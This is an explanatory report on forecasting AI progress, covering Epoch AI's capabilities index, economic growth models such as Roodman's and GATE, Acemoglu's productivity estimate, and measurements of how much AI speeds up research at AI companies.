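A forecaster who relies on one benchmark has to find another when it saturates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses an S-curve with ability on the horizontal axis instead of time:

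expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

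Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one, which puts it 22 points above the first difficulty and 22 below the second. Model C scores 50% on the hard one, so its ability is 44 points above A's, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

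A program estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They gave the program no release dates or training compute, so the roughly linear rise they found in ability over time was not built into the estimates.

The links are weakest where scores are very high or very low. If model B had scored 95% on the easy benchmark instead of 90%, model C would be 51 points above A instead of 44. Having many overlapping benchmarks reduces such errors, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Perfect scores are a problem because the curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI enters them as 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that this choice affects the results.

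### What a score means

The formula depends only on α(C − D), so its predictions stay the same if 100 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and every slope is halved. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the size of a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1, which gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with a score of 174 would be 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that comparison comes out the same in any units. The model would not be 16% more capable than GPT-5, because that percentage depends on the choice of zero.

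No score on the index means that takeoff has begun. The scale has no maximum and no human level, and Epoch AI warns that specialised models can get low scores despite being very capable in their own fields. Adding people to the scale is awkward because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so a single difficulty rating per benchmark can't fit both groups.

High scores don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the best models scored 65% on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate practical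 ability partly because they favour work that is easy to grade, and partly because developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

To get a date from the index, a forecaster has to translate it into a variable with a clearer threshold. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts index scores into METR's time horizon. The formula converts GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 into a horizon of about 57 hours, close to the roughly one working week that METR found. The conversion seems to have held up well, but it doesn't establish what time horizon an AI would need to automate research.

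### The trend since 2024

In September 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Earlier models, and later ones that don't reason this way, had improved by 6 points a year. The table compares some record scores with the reasoning-model trend.

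| Model | Released | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

The trend in the table uses records up to June 2026, so the last row, which is later, tests its prediction. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, and scored at the very top of the 90% prediction interval (164 to 174), about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call it just one data point. GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of the index, which makes a fluke in one company's model less likely. But two models released close together aren't enough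 to tell whether progress has sped up permanently or jumped once.

### Detecting a change of speed

Although the index has no threshold for takeoff, it can show whether AI is improving faster than before, because a doubling of the slope is a doubling in any units. Ho and colleagues found that the slope increased by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also put the change in April 2024, with growth rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. The newer comparison of 6 with 14 points a year gives a ratio of 2.3, but it groups models by whether they reason, so the two groups overlap in time.

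Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, judging each curve by how well it predicted scores it had not been fitted to. Three measures, the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, showed a clear acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these best. Several curves that bend upwards also did well, so the data, as with time horizons alone, don't show whether progress changed pace once or will keep getting faster.

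Acting on early signs of acceleration means accepting false alarms, though waiting for more data helps. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated scores, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

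The choice of breakpoint can also exaggerate a change. In April 2026, Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview on the AECI, its internal version of the index. Measured growth was 1.86 times as fast after the breakpoint as before it when the breakpoint was Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast when it was Opus 4.6, one model later. The second ratio was higher because the new trend line depended almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was back on the old trend.

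The choice of developers an index covers also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that Mythos Preview seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but was close to the trend on an estimated version of Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks. That can't be the whole explanation because, as a reader replied, the Epoch AI estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores. The comparison with other companies' models probably matters more, and Todd also mentions that Anthropic had been behind and may have caught up.

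In November 2025, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 150.0, while Gemini 3 Pro held the record with 153.1. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record with 162.5. Over those months, Anthropic's best score rose at about 23 points a year and the record at 17, because Anthropic started behind the record and caught up. Forecasts of industry-wide progress that use METR's estimate of faster index growth at Anthropic have to allow for that catch-up growth.

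Changes to the benchmarks can also move scores. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because most models score near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates it. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as results come in. It also changed its statistical method in November 2026, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. GPT-6 Astra's published score rose from 166 to 169 within a few months of its release, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress on the trend.

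Developers can also raise the index by improving their models mainly at the kinds of task it contains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on these conditions in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But if the difference is real, the index's doubled slope overstates how much faster AI is improving at work that is hard to check.

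## Economic output and growth

Economic output includes everything people pay for, so unlike benchmarks, it doesn't favour work that a computer can grade. A report for Open Philanthropy also sets the threshold for transformative AI at world economic growth of 20% to 30% a year. Forecasters who extrapolate output therefore don't have to guess what level counts as transformative.

Extrapolating economic growth can produce very different forecasts depending on which past period is used. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Neither electricity nor computers produced a lasting acceleration. Over the last 12,000 years, however, growth has sped up enormously. The shorter record suggests that growth will stay far below 20% a year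 throughout this century, while the longer one suggests that it will pass 20% by the early 2040s.

### Twelve thousand years of growth

Roodman explains the longer extrapolation in an essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In 10,000 BCE about 4 million people produced roughly $1.6 billion a year, in 1990 dollars. By 2019 gross world product was $74 trillion, and its latest doubling had taken only 19 years. The earliest doublings probably took millennia. The simplest equation for such a history is:

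growth rate = s × y^B

This is the earlier feedback equation, with gross world product as y, s setting the pace and B as the strength of the feedback. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. Output then becomes infinite after a finite wait:

years left = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

The equation has already failed once, when applied to world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted it to population data and announced, evidently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

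Roodman hoped that a more realistic model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. He added random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention could affect all later output, and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. The model fit the historical data well, with actual output mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. But when he started the simulations from 2019, the chance that output never became infinite was about 1 in 10^69. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

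Roodman reads the result as a sign that growth could accelerate sharply again, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy could collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

The model does worst on the modern economy. For each date, Roodman fitted the model to the earlier data and compared its prediction with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while every value since 1990 was low relative to the predictions. He concludes that the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily over the last 50 years than the model predicts.

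A curve that reaches infinity in 2047 with a B of 0.55 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but growth since 2000 had averaged only about 3.7%. Starting the same equation from 3.7% growth in 2019 moves the date from 2047 to around 2070.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Roodman argues that growth has accelerated over the long run because any number of people can use the same idea. If the world doubles its workers, capital and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles the level of technology, output quadruples. The extra output can then be invested in more of everything, including research. In Roodman's example, output rises from 1 to 4 in one generation and from 4 to 36 in the next. Standard growth models don't produce this acceleration because the economist Robert Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich a society becomes.

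Davidson suggests that the acceleration stopped because extra output no longer led to extra people. In the whole economy, as in AI research, steady growth takes more and more people looking for new ideas. For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, but birth rates fell as countries became rich.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. If AI can replace human workers, greater output could pay for more chips to run more AI workers. Labour, capital and technology would then all grow with output, as they did before birth rates fell.

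This is a good argument that growth could accelerate, but it doesn't support 2047 or any other date. It implies that growth will stay steady until AI can replace workers, and past output can't show when that will happen. A forecaster has to get the date from something else, such as training compute.

Even the conditional claim faces objections. The ancient data are rough, and until about 1800 they mostly record population, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. Energy and land may limit output even if labour is plentiful. The most common objection among economists is that output depends on many kinds of work, so the kinds AI can't do will hold back the rest.

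### Output from automated tasks

Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) includes this last objection. Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more of the tasks in the economy. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute.

The first step is a rule for converting compute into automation. In the default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. The share begins to rise when effective training compute reaches about 3 × 10^30 FLOP and gets to 100% at 3 × 10^36. In between, every tenfold increase in compute automates about 15% more of all tasks. (Using more compute to run a model can make up for some missing training.)

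*GATE* (2025) takes the upper figure from Cotra's biological anchors and the idea of a gap between the two figures from Davidson's 2023 model. Output forecasts made with GATE therefore still extrapolate compute and depend on the same uncertain threshold.

The second step converts automation into output:

Y = A × K^0.35 × T^0.65

T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and A is the level of other technology, which stays fixed. Tᵢ is the amount of work that people and AIs put into task i, and T combines all the tasks. ρ determines how much a shortage of work on one task holds back the others. If ρ were 1, extra work on any task could replace missing work on another. GATE's default is −0.65, so no amount of bookkeeping can make up for a lack of builders.

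The table gives output under these defaults, as a multiple of its original level, if AI multiplies the work done on some tasks while capital stays the same and people stay in their jobs.

| Share of tasks automated | 10 times the work | 1,000 times the work | Unlimited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 9.1 | 10 |
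| 100% | 4.5 | 89 | No limit |

If AI can do only a tenth of tasks, making it much cheaper or more plentiful adds little to output. A tenfold increase in the work done on those tasks raises output by 8%, and a further hundredfold increase raises it by less than 3% more. Most of the gains come from automating the last few tasks. The limits are higher if workers can move to the tasks that still need them, as GATE assumes by default. Unlimited AI work on 90% of tasks then multiplies output by about 45, compared with 10 if workers can't move. Extra capital would raise output further.

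### The forecast of 23% growth

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, nearly eight times the recent average of about 3%. Potlogea and Ho (2025) call this extremely unlikely in *AI and explosive growth redux*, written for Epoch AI.

GATE's developers take the model's general behaviour more seriously. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50% to 70%. Much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent the acceleration. This is compatible with the low limits in the table, because those limits apply to a fixed share of automated tasks, while in GATE the share keeps rising.

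GATE's 2027 forecast depends on a huge amount of investment. The model has a single planner who invests on behalf of every household and knows how the future will turn out. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so an AI that could do all their work would be worth an enormous sum, and the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025 to get it sooner. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that by late 2026 the United States was spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, about a thirtieth of the planner's figure. Because the investment GATE assumed never happened, the forecast can fail without showing much about how automation affects output.

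Epoch AI's model has three optional assumptions that make its forecasts more conservative: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers can't switch tasks. With all three, forecast growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. The first two reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above the actual level.

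Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain this difference. They treat it as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but say investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because real investors can't count on full automation and would have to share the gains with competitors, customers and governments.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss GATE in a podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Before reading the paper, they gave the 2027 forecast about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Their main complaint is that GATE uses one number for how easily any task can replace any other, so trimming hedges can replace driving a bus as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it. They also find the curve from compute to automation, which is a very important part of the model, largely unjustified.

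The technical paper sets its starting figure of 10% automation to match how much the world spends on computing, and it cites a study of past automation that gives a similar figure. Benzell's further claim that the number comes from nowhere is therefore unfair. Fradkin makes a better point, using the podcast's transcript as an example. Software now produces it almost for free, but without the software they probably wouldn't have had a transcript, so automating the task saved them hardly any work.

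An economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI praised it but doubted that ρ would stay constant, because an AI that begins as an assistant to experienced staff might later replace or supervise them, and new kinds of work could appear. By contrast, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt argues in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that GATE in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, and that even its aggressive preset is much slower than his median forecast.

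Epoch AI lists further problems with GATE. The model leaves out improvements in technology other than AI, which makes its projected growth too slow, and lets AI do physical work without robots, which makes growth too fast. It also ignores shortages of training data. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

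### A gain of less than 1% in ten years

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, gets a tiny effect from a calculation that also starts with tasks. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which states that a small saving on one task benefits the whole economy in proportion to what it spends on that task:

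productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu's *Don't Believe the AI Hype* cites studies of writing tasks and customer service in which AI tools saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Because labour is only part of the total cost, the overall saving on these tasks is 14.4%. Acemoglu expects AI to affect about 4.6% of tasks over ten years, which gives an economy-wide saving of 0.66% (4.6% of 14.4%), or about 0.06% a year. Total output would rise somewhat more because companies also invest in AI. Potlogea and Ho give his forecast for US output growth as less than 2% over the decade.

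This method is attractive because it relies on savings that researchers have measured, and its logic is hard to dispute. A tool that saves a seventh of the cost of a twentieth of all tasks can't transform an economy. Anyone who expects a much larger effect has to explain which of the two numbers will grow or what the formula leaves out.

Both numbers will probably grow, because the studies tested early chatbots on short tasks and the best models can now complete software tasks that take a person a week. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also objects that Acemoglu's paper dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence. The essay argues that productivity growth could double if more fields could make discoveries by using large amounts of computing. Faster research would raise productivity year after year, while the savings in Acemoglu's formula happen only once.

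| Input | Acemoglu | GATE's default run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 4.6% over ten years | 10% at the start, rising towards 100% |
| Saving on those tasks | 14.4% of their cost | Grows as compute gets cheaper |
| Delay before companies use AI | Allowed for in the 4.6% | None |
| Extra output pays for better AI | No | Yes |

If AI affected 30% of the economy and halved the cost of that part, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 15% in ten years, or about 1.4% a year. The 15% is rough because the formula is only accurate for small changes. This gain is 23 times his estimate, but still far below GATE's 23% a year. The remaining difference comes mainly from GATE's assumptions that automation spreads in a few years and keeps spreading, and that the proceeds fund more automation. Acemoglu and Epoch AI forecast the same variable and both allow for complementary tasks, so their disagreement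 comes from the other inputs and this feedback.

### How quickly companies adopt AI

The strongest case for slow growth is that people may adopt AI slowly even if it keeps improving. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption sets the pace of AI's economic effects. They distinguish between inventing better methods, turning them into products and getting people to use those products. Invention can happen quickly, but they expect adoption to take decades because organisations, habits and laws change slowly.

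Their usual comparison is electricity. Rinehart (2026) also used it in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee. Early factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. Electric power made a better layout possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign their factories.

Current evidence supports at least part of this argument. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), finds that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economist Jason Furman said in July 2026 that perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it, most haven't really started, and some have become less productive because they hired people to find uses for AI that haven't yet produced gains (reported in Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*).

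Economists call this pattern, in which productivity falls before it rises, a J-curve. A company that reorganises itself around AI pays the costs immediately and gets the benefits later. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, points out that productivity can fall in this way while the technology is improving.

AI could also spread faster than electricity did. A company can start using a new model without rebuilding anything, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself. The comparison with electricity is more convincing for AI that helps people with their jobs than for AI that can take over a whole job, including learning how the company works. It is also more convincing for hospitals and construction sites than for software companies.

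### What AI has added to output so far

Most of AI's measurable effect on the US economy has come from building data centres. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model, which covers households, companies, government, trade and financial markets. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and computing equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

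By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its trend by 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. About three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards US output. The extra demand also leads the model's central bank to raise interest rates, which discourages other investment, such as housing. Including the rise in share prices that accompanied the AI boom brings the total effect to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this result comes from one model.

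Gross world product includes the imports, such as chips made in Taiwan. But even if all the extra US spending counted and displaced nothing else, it would add about $440 billion, or 0.4% of world output. Other countries are building data centres too, though not enough to bring growth anywhere near 23%.

Furman's estimate counts spending on building AI but not what the AI then produces. That output would show up in productivity, where he describes the signs as "debatable and not large". He told Feng that AI had perhaps added a total of half a percentage point to US productivity since 2019. Spread evenly, that would be less than 0.1 points a year, close to Acemoglu's figure, although most of the gain is probably recent. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that he says some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

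Other economists disagree about whether the gains have started. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investment. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that productivity growth had slowed in 2026 and that total factor productivity was falling. A year or two of productivity data is too noisy to settle this, but none of these economists sees anything like explosive growth.

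### Why output can stay on trend while AI improves

Output can lag behind AI's abilities because companies adopt AI slowly, and also because tasks that AI can't do limit production. The second limit would remain even if every company adopted AI immediately. Automated tasks also become cheaper, so people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and further improvements in them add less to output. Output accelerates only when AI becomes able to do more kinds of work.

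Some benefits also don't appear in GDP. If a free answer from a chatbot replaces an hour with a paid adviser, measured output may fall even though the customer is better off. Benzell suggests that future economists may find, after adjusting for quality improvements, that growth early in takeoff was faster than it looked. Unmeasured benefits could explain a modest shortfall in measured growth, but probably not one of 20% a year.

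A software-only singularity, which needs no new chips, could begin while factories, shops and hospitals carry on as before. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that their model, GATE, can't represent this. In GATE, software can become many times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grows absurdly fast, such as by 1,000% a year. Ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is therefore strong evidence against GATE's default run, but only weak evidence against a forecast in which AI first transforms the companies that build it.

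## How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI transforms the companies that build it before it transforms the wider economy, the change should appear first in the speed of their research, so forecasters who extrapolate uplift look at that speed. But "uplift" has three different meanings, and one company can have a very different number for each.

### Coding, research labour and progress

Coding uplift is how much faster people write software with AI. Labour uplift is the speedup across everything researchers do, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try next. Progress acceleration is how much faster a company's models improve.

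*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt, defines a company's labour uplift as 4 if the company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up for technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour. Hiring four times as many people would be worth less, because larger teams need more coordination.

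Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast, and researchers used to spend half their time on it. If they keep doing the same mix of work, a job that took ten hours now takes 6.7, so labour uplift is 1.5. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, and compute stays on its old trend, algorithms improve √1.5, or 1.22, times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress and extra training compute for the rest, the models improve 1.15 times as fast as before.

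### What trials and surveys have found

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of the gap, and those tools were much weaker than today's. In February, METR (2026) reported newer data in which developers using AI worked at 1.04 to 1.2 times their normal speed. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

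Surveys give higher numbers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Some of the difference probably comes from work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. By these estimates, the gain from AI more than tripled in a year, from 30% to 100%, but would grow by only half in the next, to 150%.

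The highest figures come from Anthropic's staff. In company surveys, their estimate of coding uplift rose from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 4 in seven months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026 they were giving a factor of about 12 in informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji. In April, Greenblatt had thought even a labour uplift of 4 was very unlikely, and privately estimated 1.7.

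METR (2026) also criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that its models could not yet automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". These flaws make the surveys a weak basis for any precise figure, though not all of them exaggerate uplift.

Counting code avoids relying on impressions but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2021–2024 level, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If code and all other work contribute equally to research, and AI speeds up only the code, eight times the code makes researchers √8, or 2.8, times as productive. But AI tends to write longer code. In METR's early trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6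 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 lowers the productivity estimate from 2.8 to 2.1. If half of the remaining code has almost no value, the estimate falls to 1.5.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot experiment with a more promising approach. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, which METR assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so the improvement was rapid. But the result comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work AI is best at, and the experiment didn't measure how much either model helps compared with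 no AI.

### How often agents finish a research task

Another kind of evidence is the share of research tasks that AI agents complete without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

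A completion rate can be roughly converted into an uplift. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of a task's usual time checking the agent's work and redoes every failure from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes 87% of its former time, an uplift of 1.15. At 46%, it takes 64%, an uplift of 1.56. Monitoring training runs would be 3.2 times as fast and inference coding only 1.2 times. A project that needs equal amounts of both would speed up by a factor of 1.7, because most of its time would then go to inference coding.

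The real effect could be larger, since agents can work in parallel and overnight, and a failed attempt may still contain useful code. It could be smaller, because the rate covers only the tasks researchers chose to hand over. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had cautioned that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as its measures of code and experiments.

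### A rule with three parameters

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 rule converts uplift to a date by assuming that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. With Daniel Kokotajlo's medians (an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder and a doubling time of 5 months), the rule gives May 2028, after log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings.

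All three numbers are estimates rather than direct measurements. The 2 is a compromise between METR's trials, the Anthropic survey that gave 4, and Greenblatt's 1.7. Kokotajlo started with a doubling time of about 2 months, which the Anthropic surveys imply. He raised it to 3.5 months because one model in the series, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. He then raised it to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. In the AI Futures Model, an Automated Coder's uplift is 32. Kokotajlo lowered that to 20 because companies can also use AI for coding work that it does less efficiently than people.

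The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of METR's range | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4, as in the Anthropic survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 6.9 months, as METR's survey answers imply | January 2029 |
| Automated Coder has an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

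The main attraction of this rule is that its forecast is the least sensitive to the choice of threshold. Whether an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20 or 32 changes the forecast date by four months, whereas the choice of required time horizon can change it by years.

Biased surveys can still give the right doubling time if staff always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor, because that factor cancels out of the growth rate. It doesn't cancel if the bias grows, which could easily happen as the tools become more impressive to use. The rule also needs today's uplift, and even a constant bias in that estimate shifts the forecast date.

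The exponential is only an approximation. In the full model, uplift grows faster than exponentially near the end, because only the few tasks that still need people limit it. The simple rule also leaves out any acceleration of AI progress along the way.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) measures how fast the company's models were improving and then examines why. It draws on unusually close access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of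 its models for the work. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that these details could help other companies speed up. METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

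The benchmark analysis is public. It uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
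| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main figure means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. But as Brinsa explains, the 95% interval covers only errors in the models' scores, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to treat the difficulty of the tasks. METR found that most of the alternatives, which give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, fit the data about equally well, so this wider range better reflects what the index alone can establish.

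Mowshowitz considers the unreleased models the strongest part of the public evidence. From the released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to normal. Adding newer internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely.

The drop to 1.4 with all developers included is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look larger. On the public evidence, both the 1.4 and the slow start suggest that the true figure is more likely to be somewhat below 2 than above it. METR, which also had the redacted evidence, still settled on about 2.

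The team was not unanimous on the pace and was less sure of the cause, but guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause but thought that factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff also disagreed among themselves. One researcher described trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

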